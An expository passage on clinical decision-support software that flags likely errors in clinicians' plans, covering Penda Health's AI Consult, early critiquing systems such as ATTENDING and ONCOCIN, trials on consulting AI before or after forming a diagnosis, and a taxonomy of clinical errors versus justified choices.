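# AI assistants that model a clinician's reasoning and flag likely errors

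## How software comments on a clinician's decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient during care. A clinician is anyone who diagnoses and treats patients, including nurses and clinical officers as well as doctors. Such software has existed since the 1970s. Much of it checks for one narrow hazard, such as two drugs that interact badly, or proposes its own answer. A less familiar design reviews what the clinician has already written. It checks whether the findings, diagnosis and plan are consistent with one another and with accepted practice, and comments only where something looks like an error, leaving the decision to the clinician.

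### Where errors enter a visit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of a 17-month-old child whose mother came to a clinic in Nairobi because the child had diarrhoea. The visit is ordinary and includes every stage at which a clinician can make a mistake.

A visit starts with the chief complaint, which is the problem that brought the patient in, and vital signs such as temperature, pulse and breathing rate. This child weighed 11.5 kg and had a temperature of 37.1 °C. Errors at this point are mostly omissions. If a child arrives with a cough and difficulty breathing and nobody counts the breaths, an emergency can go unnoticed even though the rest of the record looks sensible.

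The history and the examination come next. The mother reported several watery stools since the morning, with mucus but no blood, and no fever. The clinician looked for dehydration and found none. Errors at this stage are usually unasked questions or unchecked signs, though a note can also contain a contradiction, such as "no fever" beside a temperature of 40 °C. For a different child, ten months old with loose stools, the clinician at first left out how often the stools came, which matters for judging the risk of dehydration.

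A clinician can err by skipping a test the case needs or by ordering one that cannot help. For a 30-year-old woman with vaginal itching and discharge, the clinician ordered only a urine test, when a swab would have been directly relevant to her complaint. Microscopy of a toddler's stool showed mucus but no blood or parasites.

The clinician then wrote down a diagnosis, gastroenteritis. A diagnosis can be wrong, more specific than the evidence supports, too vague to guide treatment, or reasonable but incomplete. For example, another child, two and a half years old and vomiting, had a blood count that pointed clearly to anaemia, but the clinician diagnosed only tonsillitis.

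Treatment comes last and covers advice, referral and follow-up as well as drugs. The toddler's plan was oral rehydration solution, zinc, and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some gut parasites. The first two are standard, but nothing in the record supported metronidazole, because the microscope had shown no parasites and the illness was uncomplicated. Korom writes in *Bridging the implementation gap* that many clinicians are quick to prescribe antibiotics for childhood diarrhoea even though rehydration solution and zinc work best. According to MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support at Penda Health*, small clinics with tight funds and an uneven flow of patients have a strong financial incentive to over-treat.

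An early error can also cause later ones. A missing vital sign can lead to the wrong test and then the wrong diagnosis, and the treatment may be correct for that diagnosis. Comparing only the prescription with the diagnosis would then reveal no error. This is a reason to check each stage against everything before it while the patient is still in the room.

### Records, rules and language models

A program can check only what the clinician has entered. Many clinics use an electronic medical record for this, a database that holds each patient's notes, test results and orders. Some entries go in structured fields (age, temperature, drug, dose), and others are free text, which clinicians type quickly and with many abbreviations.

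The older way to check a record is a fixed-rule alert. A programmer writes a condition in advance, such as a prescription of aspirin for a young child, and the software shows a warning whenever the condition holds. Rules are predictable and easy to inspect, but they cover only the situations that somebody foresaw. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that in poorer countries such tools have also required too much data entry and fitted poorly into clinical routine.

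A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text that writes text in response to instructions. It can process a hurried free-text note and comment on a combination of findings for which nobody wrote a rule, but it is less predictable than software that follows written rules. It can produce false statements in fluent prose. As Agweyu and colleagues point out, most of its training text also comes from rich countries, where the common diseases, available drugs and style of note-taking differ from those in poorer ones.

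### Four responses to one prescription

Suppose a program receives the toddler's record, including the metronidazole. Its output could take several forms, and the form affects how much of the reasoning the clinician does.

A *recommendation* is the system's own proposal of a diagnosis or treatment. Here it might be to give oral rehydration solution and zinc, but no antibiotic. The system can produce this from the findings alone, so it could be the same whether the clinician had prescribed metronidazole, something else or nothing.

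A *critique* is a comment, with reasons, on a plan the clinician has already formed. For example, the software might object to metronidazole in a plan because the stool test found no parasites and uncomplicated gastroenteritis does not require the drug. It would not mention the rehydration solution and zinc in the same plan, since nothing is wrong with them.

A *verdict* is a rating of the clinician's decision or performance, made for the clinician or for someone else. For the same prescription, it might be "treatment: 2 out of 5". Korom and colleagues had outside physicians score visits on this kind of scale and counted a 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error. Such a score is useful to a researcher or a supervisor, but it gives the prescribing clinician very little to act on.

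A *flag* is a notice that some part of a note or plan may be an error. Here it would be a mark against the metronidazole. The word describes how a comment is delivered more than what it contains, so a flag may carry a critique, a recommendation, both, or only a colour. The error is only a possible one because the clinician could have a good reason that isn't in the record.

### AI Consult and the clinics that built it

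Penda Health, a social enterprise founded in 2012, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and records more than a thousand patient visits a day. Its error-flagging tool is called AI Consult.

Its users are clinical officers. In Kenya, a clinical officer completes three years of academic training and a one-year supervised internship, then diagnoses and treats patients of every age, largely without a doctor present. This arrangement reflects a shortage of doctors. Agweyu and colleagues put sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, says the team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to turn to.

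Penda moved to an electronic record in 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it added fixed rules to the record, in the form of decision trees that gave reminders for some common conditions. Clinicians followed the relevant guidelines more closely, but the rules were narrow, and Korom and colleagues report that weaknesses in history-taking, diagnosis and management remained. This is roughly what one would expect, since a guideline for treating a condition does not help a clinician who has diagnosed the wrong one.

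The first AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, replaced the narrow rules with a language model that clinicians could call on when they wanted it. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a single button in the record that offered a choice of prompts. A clinician could ask for long or short feedback on the whole case, or for a management plan. A fourth option, added that September, rated the clinician's documentation. In the vocabulary above, the feedback was a critique, the management plan was a recommendation, and the rating was a small verdict. Short feedback made up 61% of about 75,500 requests.

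The drawback was that clinicians had to press a button to get the software's help. Obong'o and colleagues found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. (Korom and colleagues give a figure of about 60%, without saying which months it covers.) Clinicians tended to press the button when a case seemed complex or unclear and to skip it when the case looked familiar. But a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to press it, and Obong'o and colleagues conclude that clinicians' overconfidence will make a tool that waits for requests less effective. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) adds that asking for help interrupted the conversation with the patient.

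So in January 2025 Penda released a second version, which runs automatically in the background of every visit. "AI Consult" means this version unless another is named.

### How the background version works

The check starts when the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (chief complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, medications) and moves on to another. Penda at first ran it only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward.

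At each check, the record system sends OpenAI's GPT-4o a new message with two parts. The first is a set of standing instructions for that stage of the visit, which describe the setting, summarise relevant guidelines and give worked examples. The second is the patient's data up to that point, without names or other identifiers. A check on the diagnosis therefore includes the complaint, the notes and the test results, and a check on the treatment also includes the diagnosis. GPT-4o was chosen for its speed, because a comment is of little use once the clinician has moved on. Slower models that reason at length might have handled hard cases better. Penda got the average wait below three seconds.

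The instructions contain a lot of local knowledge, some of it drawn from past errors. Clinicians had complained to Obong'o and colleagues that the 2024 version mistook Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic. The later instructions explicitly describe it as a cough syrup.

The model must return exactly one colour, a reason for it and an action for the clinician to consider. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Penda added the tick after noticing that clinicians, seeing nothing, sat waiting in case an alert was on its way. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The instructions define yellow and red separately for each stage, with thresholds that Penda adjusted through repeated testing. In outline:

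| Stage | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint and vital signs | Some essential vital signs missing, or a worrying complaint without clear signs of an emergency | A possible emergency, or no vital signs at all |
| History and examination | Adequate, but more detail would help | A gap or contradiction that prevents a proper diagnosis |
| Tests | A useful test missing, or a test of little value | An essential test missing, or a test with no bearing on the complaint |
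| Diagnosis | Plausible but still uncertain | In conflict with the findings, or silent on a serious condition |
| Treatment | Acceptable but not the first choice, or a drug of doubtful value | An unsafe or unnecessary drug, a wrong dose, or an essential treatment missing |

These instructions are in English and are less precise than code. For example, the text for vital signs puts a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate under yellow in one place and under red in another. A programmer would have to pick one, but here the model chooses case by case, with a worked example rated red as a guide.

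Njeri, a clinician, described seeing a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and taking it for a cold. A yellow flag pointed to the boy's raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The flag prompted an examination that the recorded heart rate already justified, but it did not supply a diagnosis.

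The flag for the toddler with diarrhoea was red because metronidazole is "not indicated in uncomplicated gastroenteritis with no identified protozoal infection" (one caused by single-celled parasites). The suggested action was to stop the metronidazole and continue the rehydration solution and zinc. A single flag can therefore combine a critique, a short recommendation and, through its colour, something close to a grade.

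The clinician removed the metronidazole. The revised plan also specified 115 ml of rehydration solution after every loose stool. For a child of 11.5 kg, this matches the 10 ml per kilogram in the model's instructions for diarrhoea without dehydration. The clinician could have acknowledged the red window and left the prescription as it was. A hard stop, by contrast, blocks an order until the clinician changes it or someone separately approves it. When a clinician edits the plan, the check runs again on the new version and returns a new colour.

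## The difference between recommending, critiquing and judging

During the toddler's visit, the clinician proposed metronidazole, GPT-4o checked the proposal, and the clinician decided to drop it. If the child had come back sicker that evening, the mother would have wanted an explanation from the clinician. Proposing, checking, deciding and answering for the result are separate jobs, and choosing between a recommendation, a critique and a verdict mostly means choosing who does each one.

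| Role of the system | Who proposes | Who checks | Who decides | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The system | The clinician | The clinician | The clinician, for a plan that began in the software |
| Critique | The clinician | The system | The clinician | The clinician, for the clinician's own plan |
| Verdict | The clinician | The system | Whoever acts on the rating | The clinician, to whoever reads the rating |

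The clinician answers for the result in every row, though liability law is more complicated. The rows differ mainly in how well the other jobs prepare the clinician to do that. With a recommendation, the clinician has to check the system's plan. Checking a plan for the toddler properly means going through the history, the signs of dehydration and the stool result. This is most of the work of making the plan, and a hurried clinician can skip it without anyone noticing. With a critique, the clinician has already done this work, and the system checks the plan.

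A verdict changes what the clinician has at stake. A treatment score of 2 out of 5 might rest on the same reasoning as a flag against metronidazole, but once a supervisor can see the score, the clinician has an interest in writing notes that score well. A red mark that only the prescriber sees is a critique, but it becomes a verdict if it goes into a monthly report to management. A hard stop differs from both because it can take the decision away from the clinician and give it to whoever approves exceptions.

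### ATTENDING, a critic for anaesthetic plans

Designers modelled critiquing systems on the way one doctor comments on another's plan. *Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994) describes a junior surgeon treating a patient who has a gunshot wound to the abdomen and is losing blood fast. The surgeon plans a CT scan and then surgery. A senior doctor who is watching interrupts to point out that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information sooner, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upward. The senior doctor then leaves the case with the junior.

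The first program that its field described as a critiquing system was ATTENDING, which shares its name with the American term for a senior hospital doctor, the attending physician. Perry Miller built it in Yale's anaesthesiology department in the early 1980s. Before an operation, an anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems and a proposed anaesthetic plan. The plan included the drug that would put the patient to sleep (induction) and the method of passing a breathing tube (intubation).

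ATTENDING stored the possible anaesthetics in an "augmented decision network", a branching map in which broad choices led to narrower ones. General or regional anaesthesia would be a broad choice, and how to intubate a narrower one. Links in the map led to blocks of knowledge about how a given medical problem affects an anaesthetic. Suppose a patient has asthma and ate shortly before an emergency operation. The block for asthma might include the risk that inserting a breathing tube while the patient is only lightly asleep will set off a spasm of the airways. The block for a full stomach might include the risk that a slow induction will give the patient time to vomit and inhale the vomit.

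The program then compared the risks of the anaesthetist's plan with those of other routes through the map. In this example the risks conflict, because a fast induction protects against inhaled vomit, while a slow, deep one protects against spasm. If the operation were on a leg, numbing only the leg might avoid the tube. In *ATTENDING*, Miller (1983) calls the comparison heuristic, meaning it used rules of thumb about risk and benefit.

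Finally, ATTENDING produced a critique in English prose. A component called PROSENET kept the organisation of the content separate from the sentences that expressed it, so that even a complicated analysis could produce readable paragraphs. The critique discussed the risks of the techniques, suggested alternatives and confirmed the acceptable decisions. This made it wordier than AI Consult's green tick, but confirmation is useful to a learner. Miller (1983) reports in *Medical Plan-Analysis* that ATTENDING was being used experimentally to teach anaesthesia residents, who are doctors in specialist training.

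Miller chose anaesthesia partly because competent anaesthetists differ in their choices. A doctor's choice may depend on personal experience, or on something about the patient that is hard to put into a knowledge base. As Gertner explains the reasoning, if a program appears to give the one right answer, some doctors may take its advice too literally, and others may stop using it after disagreeing with it too often. In 1983, when his system was still a prototype, Miller suggested that critique might be more acceptable and might avoid some "social, medical, and medicolegal drawbacks".

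### ONCOCIN's change of roles

ONCOCIN was a program built at Stanford to help doctors give chemotherapy. It encoded protocols, the written schedules that cancer clinics often follow, which specify the drugs, the doses and the adjustments to make when, for instance, a patient's blood counts fall. At first it recommended the treatment for each visit, and a doctor who wanted something else had to override the recommendation and justify the change every time. Users disliked this so much that the developers reversed the order, so that the doctor proposed a treatment first and the program then critiqued it. *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans* (Langlotz and Shortliffe, 1983) describes the new version.

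ONCOCIN still worked out its own treatment, but it did not display it at once. It waited for the doctor to enter a plan, arranged that plan as a hierarchy of decisions and compared it with its own, step by step. For example, if the protocol called for the full dose of a drug and the doctor had entered three-quarters of it, the program would list the difference and offer an explanation. If the doctor accepted, it displayed an English version of the rule behind its dose and added the facts supporting that rule to an agenda, a list of further topics the doctor could ask about. The doctor could follow the explanation as far as seemed useful, or ignore it.

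The critiquing version used the same medical knowledge as the original and preferred the same treatment, but it changed the order in which the doctor's and the program's plans appeared. It also required the program to explain any disagreement, whereas the original had required the doctor to justify departing from the program. "Recommendation" and "critique" are therefore better thought of as roles than as kinds of software, since a critic can contain a complete recommender.

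Gertner points out that the doctor had to ask for the critique item by item, which was awkward and slow. That might be acceptable for a consultation before treatment starts, but it would be unworkable with a bleeding patient. Penda had a milder form of the same problem with the button in its first AI Consult.

### The case against the "Greek Oracle"

Randolph Miller (not the Miller behind ATTENDING) and Fred Masarie had worked at the University of Pittsburgh on INTERNIST-1, which covered diagnosis across internal medicine and was one of the best-known programs that made recommendations. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) they criticised the role such programs gave the doctor. The doctor brings the program a puzzling case, hands over the findings and waits for an answer, much as a visitor to Delphi would.

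Miller and Masarie objected that this wastes the doctor's knowledge. The doctor has met the patient and can tell which findings are reliable, while the program has only a list of findings. They wanted the doctor to direct the work, taking what was useful from the program and discarding the rest.

This argument rules out a passive doctor, but a doctor could be active without being critiqued, for example by using the program as a reference book or by asking it for a list of diagnoses to consider. More premises are needed to show that the doctor should go first and the system should comment.

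### The argument for critique, premise by premise

Put together from these sources, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The clinician knows things about the patient that the record omits.
2. For many patients, more than one plan is acceptable.
3. The person who answers for a decision must hold the reasons for it.
4. A clinician who commits to a plan before seeing the system's answer keeps thinking independently.
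5. Therefore the clinician should form the plan and the system should comment on it.

A simpler argument for critics is that doctors are more likely to accept them. Gertner notes that doctors have tended to reject software they found intrusive, slow or threatening to their judgement. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critics for fields where users are "unwilling to cede decision-making". This explains why a clinic might get more use out of a critic, but not why patients would be better off, which the numbered premises are meant to explain.

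A free-text note typed in ten minutes omits things. The toddler's clinician might have heard that a sibling had just tested positive for a parasite and not typed it. A critic reads the same incomplete record as a recommender, so it will go wrong in the same places, but its mistakes are easier for the clinician to catch. A clinician who prescribed metronidazole because of the sibling can see at once that the flag doesn't apply, but one who receives a ready-made plan without metronidazole may never think about the sibling.

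Sometimes a fact is missing from the record because nobody asked about it, so the clinician doesn't have it either. A recommender can also ask questions instead of relying only on the existing record, as INTERNIST-1 did.

Gertner infers that there is seldom one correct approach, because training, experience and available equipment all vary. One of ATTENDING's successors dealt with high blood pressure, where doctors could choose among a huge number of drugs and knowledge was changing quickly. A program that proposed one drug would have contradicted the choices of many sensible doctors.

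How much it matters that several plans can be acceptable depends on the decision. Gertner contrasts medicine with kitchen design, where nearly everything is preference and a critic need only check for broken constraints, such as building code violations. In medicine, guidelines make some plans distinctly better than others, so Gertner concludes that a medical critic should usually work out its own solution but not mention unimportant differences between that solution and the clinician's plan. If it reported every difference, it would in effect be recommending its own plan. A recommender could also allow for variety by listing several acceptable plans. The existence of several acceptable plans is therefore a reason for tolerance in either kind of system, and it favors critiquing only because a critic can leave a reasonable plan alone without listing every alternative.

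It seems right that the clinician accountable for a plan should be able to tell the patient why it suits them, and should notice when it stops suiting them. If the toddler is vomiting the next day, somebody needs to know that the first plan assumed the child could drink. Requiring the clinician to understand all the reasoning behind the plan would be too strict, since clinicians rely every day on laboratory machines whose workings they could not explain, and nobody thinks they are shirking their responsibility. How much the clinician must understand is a question about responsibility, which no experiment could settle.

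Critique makes the clinician more likely to know the reasons for the final plan, because the plan starts with the clinician's own reasons. It does not guarantee this, since a clinician who deletes a drug just to clear a red warning window has no clinical reason for that change. A good explanation attached to a recommendation might have the same effect as critique, provided that the clinician reads it.

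**Committing first protects independent thought.** This is the premise that experiments can test and the one on which the order of work most depends. In a thesis on the design of AI decision support, Zhang studied how people decide and reached a compatible conclusion, that recommendations can help but should come toward the end of the process. Trials in a blood bank and with hospital doctors give more direct evidence, but they support somewhat different conclusions.

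### When the critic is out of its depth

Before a transfusion, a laboratory has to know whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A medical technologist tests the patient's serum against a panel of red cells whose surface markers are known. If a cell carries a marker and does not react, the technologist can usually rule out the antibody against that marker. The antibodies that remain must account for the reactions that did occur. The task takes many small inferences, and one wrong elimination can make the final answer wrong.

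AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, let technologists identify antibodies on screen. They marked their intermediate conclusions as they worked, so the program could check the steps as well as the final answer, and it commented when a step looked wrong. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared technologists using this critic with technologists who had no decision support, on four cases, in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995). The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). The journal version of the evaluation, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, followed in 1999.

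One of the four cases was included because AIDA's knowledge was not fully adequate for it, so a technologist who simply deferred to the program could go wrong. Systems that do part of the reasoning themselves tend to fail badly in such cases, because users have trouble recovering once the system has gone wrong. The technologists with the critic did no worse than the unaided ones and may have done better, though the difference was only a trend. Guerlain and colleagues suggest that people who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning when it comments on theirs.

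That trend is encouraging for the premise, but it comes from a single case, so it is weak evidence. The experiment also compared the critic with no support at all, so it shows that a critic can help, but not that a critic is better than a recommender with equal knowledge.

### Consulting the AI before or after

More recently, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied the order directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They recruited 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions.

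In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case, read the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their answers. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors wrote their answers first, using ordinary references such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis, and revised or kept their answers. Both groups could also see a synthesis, a table that listed the doctor's diagnoses beside the model's, showed where they agreed, and gave a critique of each diagnosis. The trial therefore compared two mixtures of recommendation and critique, and did not isolate either.

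Graders scored each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Everett and colleagues used the AI-second group's first answers as the unaided baseline.

| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
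| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups beat the baseline. The three-point gap between them was not statistically significant, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points. But the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the score that matter most to a patient, and that difference was significant. They were also slightly quicker, averaging 631 seconds a case against 688, though that difference could be chance.

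Doctors who thought for themselves before seeing the model did, if anything, slightly worse, which is awkward for the premise about committing first. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model's answers are more persuasive when doctors see them before finishing their own reasoning, as an earlier study found in radiology. Committing first should prevent that effect, but here the effect did no visible harm on average. This is probably because a doctor who relies on the model will usually do better if the model scores 87% and the unaided doctor 75%.

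A doctor's independent judgment is useful when the model is wrong. Unlike one of AIDA's trials, this trial was not designed around such cases, but its results hint at some. After doctors in the AI-second group saw the model's output, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, by a single point in all but one of the 12. In the AI-first group, one doctor noticed that the model had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold. So a doctor who sees the model's output first can still check it, at least when the error is visible in the text.

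The AI-second condition also had handicaps. The model omitted the synthesis in 10% of cases, and six doctors departed from the instructions, some by pasting in the case without their own answers. A model that has read the doctor's answers may shift toward them, which makes its second opinion less independent than it looks. Doctors in this condition improved on their first answers, but part of that improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

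The AI improved scores mostly by removing very low ones, not by lifting every answer by the same amount. Preventing the worst answers is close to what a critic is supposed to do, so an error-flagging tool might achieve much of the benefit while commenting on a minority of cases.

### If the system is right more often, why should the clinician decide?

All of this assumes that the clinician's decision is worth protecting. An opponent can reply that patients care much more about getting the right diagnosis than about who reached it. When the system is more accurate, leaving the decision with the clinician means accepting avoidable errors.

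Recent results strongly support this objection. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft described in *Science* in October 2026. The system works through a case in steps. Several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them, and choose the next question or test by weighing its expected value against its cost. *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), a Korean news report by 박 (2026), gives the results on 304 of the hardest cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO was right in 83% of them. Generalist doctors were right in 36% with access to textbooks and internet searches, and in 22% without. On more typical cases, drawn from American emergency admissions, the system was right in 80% and the doctors in 47%.

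Other studies have also found programs outperforming doctors. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) covers an earlier study in which an OpenAI model, given patients' profiles and histories, reached a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. TraumAID, an older rule-based planner, had a similar result. Expert judges reviewed 97 trauma cases for its developers and found the doctors' actual care unacceptable in 14 and the program's plans unacceptable in 4. Gertner, who reports those figures, was nevertheless building a critic on top of TraumAID.

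*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions and in tasks where the AI was better than the person. The trial that prompted *From tool to teammate* had found the same pattern in diagnosis, where doctors using a standard GPT-4 chatbot scored well below the chatbot by itself.

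Some arithmetic explains why this happens so easily. Let *s* be the share of cases in which only the system is right, and *h* the share in which only the clinician is right. Suppose the clinician accepts the system's answer in a fraction *p* of the first kind and keeps the correct answer in a fraction *q* of the second. Assume, for simplicity, that working together changes nothing when both are right or both are wrong. Then the pair beats the system alone only if

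*h* × *q* > *s* × (1 − *p*).

In Microsoft's emergency cases, the system led clinicians by 33 percentage points, so *s*, the share of cases only the system gets right, is 33 points higher than *h*, the share only the clinician gets right. If *h* is 5%, then *s* is 38%. To beat the system, clinicians using it would have to accept its correct answer in more than 87% of the cases they would otherwise have missed, even if they never gave up a correct answer of their own. The assumption most favourable to clinicians is that they were right every time the system was wrong, which makes *h* 20% and *s* 53%. They would then still have to accept more than 62%.

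Beating the unaided clinician is far easier, since it requires only that *s* × *p* be greater than *h* × (1 − *q*). With the same 5% and 38%, clinicians who wrongly abandoned every correct answer of their own would still do better than they would unaided if they accepted more than about 13% of the system's good corrections. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' other finding, that people with AI generally did better than people without it. So the objection is strongest where the system could really replace the clinician, and much weaker where a clinician will be there anyway.

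### Replies to the objection

One reply is that Microsoft's study favored the AI by comparing it with generalists. *TechCrunch*, as 박 relates, objected that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. That objection is fair for a large hospital but has little force at Penda, where there is often no specialist to call. The emergency cases weaken it further, since generalists do see such patients.

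The stronger version of this reply is that a simulated case leaves out part of the clinician's task, since somebody has already examined the patient and the answer to a well-chosen question is in the file. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to patients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models now outscore most physicians on structured clinical tests, but that nearly half of clinical AI studies still use simulated scenarios. This argument for the clinician's role is weakening, because the study behind the 67% figure also compared AI and human second opinions on real, randomly selected emergency patients. Medical Brief's coverage cautions, however, that the study "does not demonstrate that AI is safe for routine clinical use".

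A diagnosis is also only part of a plan. Two patients with the same correct diagnosis may need different treatment because one cannot afford the drug or cannot return for a follow-up visit. The accuracy figures for MAI-DxO don't measure treatment decisions like these. The premises about missing information and acceptable alternatives still largely apply to such decisions, even if the system's diagnosis is better.

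The finding that AI performs worse when paired with people may also depend on how the two work together. In Everett and colleagues' trial, neither group of doctors scored significantly below the AI alone, whereas the earlier trial, with the same cases and scoring, had found a large gap. Everett and colleagues credit the custom instructions, which made the model compare its reasoning with the doctor's. They may be right, but the doctors' experience also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. Closing the gap is also a modest achievement, because the doctors still added nothing measurable to the model's own performance.

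People can add something only if they know things the model does not. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a study of 35 cases that tested whether doctors and models each improve with the other's input. Residents became more accurate when they could consult a strong model's list of possible diagnoses. The models also improved when they received the doctors' lists, particularly when these combined several doctors' views. The study was small and included no senior doctors, but it suggests that doctors can add something to the models' diagnoses.

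Developers can also train a model to be most accurate where clinicians are weakest. Everett and colleagues cite 2020 work by Wilder and colleagues, who trained a model this way to complement human pathologists in detecting cancer in tissue samples. For an error-flagging tool, this is a better target than overall accuracy. A system that is right in 80% of cases helps very little if the clinician would have got those cases right anyway, and a less accurate one could be valuable if it catches what clinicians miss.

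The accuracy results change the argument for critique. In 1983 Miller could defend the anaesthetist's control partly because the program knew less than the anaesthetist. That defence no longer holds for diagnosis from a complete written case. But somebody still has to examine the child, find out what the family can manage, and answer to the mother if the plan fails. If a system comes to do the first two reliably, the case for having the clinician propose first will rest on accountability alone. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients in the emergency department and on the wards at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should give some idea of how much of the advantage remains outside a simulation.

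## What counts as an error and what counts as a choice

A critiquing program that leaves the decision with the clinician needs a basis for choosing what to comment on. Gertner advised ignoring unimportant differences between the clinician's plan and the program's own, but this leaves open what makes a difference important. A plan can differ from a guideline because the clinician clicked the wrong option, the clinician lacked some knowledge, a drug was out of stock, or the patient wanted something else. Software that only compares the plan with the guideline will find the same mismatch in all four cases.

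### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists sort errors by what the person meant to do. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action the person did not intend. In one of Norman's examples, a driver means to stop at the fish store but follows the familiar route home. James Reason gives a medical example in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, in which a physician who knows the right dose is 0.5 milligrams writes a prescription for 5.

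A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a busy nurse forgets a dose and gives it late. A mistake is an action carried out as intended, but under a plan unsuited to its aim. Reason's example involves aminoglycosides, a group of antibiotics whose dose doctors must adjust for patients with kidney disease. One doctor knows this but uses the wrong formula. A more junior doctor doesn't know that kidney disease matters and prescribes the ordinary dose.

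Any of these routes could put the same wrong number in the chart, but the useful comment depends on the route. The physician who wrote 5 for 0.5 only needs to look at the number again, while the junior doctor needs an explanation. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, make a similar distinction for critiquing software. They recommend a prompt when users have the relevant knowledge but are overlooking it, and on-the-spot teaching when they lack it.

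Writers disagree about how much the word "error" covers. According to *What do family physicians consider an error*, the most common definition in the medical literature comes from the American Institute of Medicine and includes both a sound plan that goes wrong in execution and a wrong plan for reaching an aim. Both parts compare what people did with what they wanted, and a critic needs to make the same comparison.

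### Departures and differences of values

A departure from a guideline is any plan that differs from the published recommendation, whatever the reason. The toddler's metronidazole, for instance, departed from standard treatment for simple diarrhoea. The clinician might have picked the wrong drug from a list, believed that all diarrhoea needs an antibiotic, or known something that was not in the note.

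*The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* separates errors, which are unintended, from violations, which are deliberate. The distinction is useful, but "violation" is a poor name for a justified departure, which is a deliberate deviation from usual practice for a reason that holds for the particular patient. One Penda clinician complained to Korom and colleagues that AI Consult gave red flags for injected drugs even when the note recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Tablets are usually preferable, but they don't help a patient who cannot keep them down.

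In a difference of values, people agree on the facts and disagree about which outcome matters more. Suppose a doctor and a patient both accept that surgery for a slow-growing prostate cancer would slightly lower the risk of dying from it and might cause incontinence. The doctor would choose the operation and the patient would not. More information about the tumour might change the odds, but they could still disagree about how much avoiding incontinence matters.

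### The test behind a flag

To flag errors without taking over the plan, an assistant needs a way to tell errors from choices. It should flag an action when the action probably won't achieve the clinician's own aim, or when the clinician has a fact wrong or is missing one.

The 5-milligram prescription is an error because the prescriber meant to give 0.5. The unadjusted antibiotic is an error because it doesn't meet the aim of curing the infection without poisoning the patient, and because the junior doctor didn't know about the kidneys. The injection for the vomiting patient is a choice, since it serves the aim better than tablets would. Declining the prostate operation is also a choice, provided the patient has understood the risks correctly.

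The standard is the clinician's aim rather than the guideline because the clinician can then confirm or reject the flag. Most physicians would change "5 mg" at once if it were pointed out, and be grateful, but a clinician told that tablets are the usual choice would learn nothing. The test includes the word "probably" because the software has to infer the aim from the note, which may contain little about it.

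A clinician may have checked something without recording it. If the note gives no breathing rate for a child, the clinician may still have counted the breaths, so it is more accurate for the assistant to ask about the count than to report that it was skipped.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Researchers have applied this test to very large numbers of decisions involving one kind of slip, in which a hospital clinician orders a drug or test in the wrong patient's electronic record. The aim is hardly ever in doubt, because the clinician meant the order for another patient.

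In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) used hospital order logs to count orders placed for the wrong patient. A clinician who notices the slip usually cancels the order and enters it again for the right patient. The researchers therefore searched the logs for orders that a clinician cancelled within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. They called the method "retract-and-reorder".

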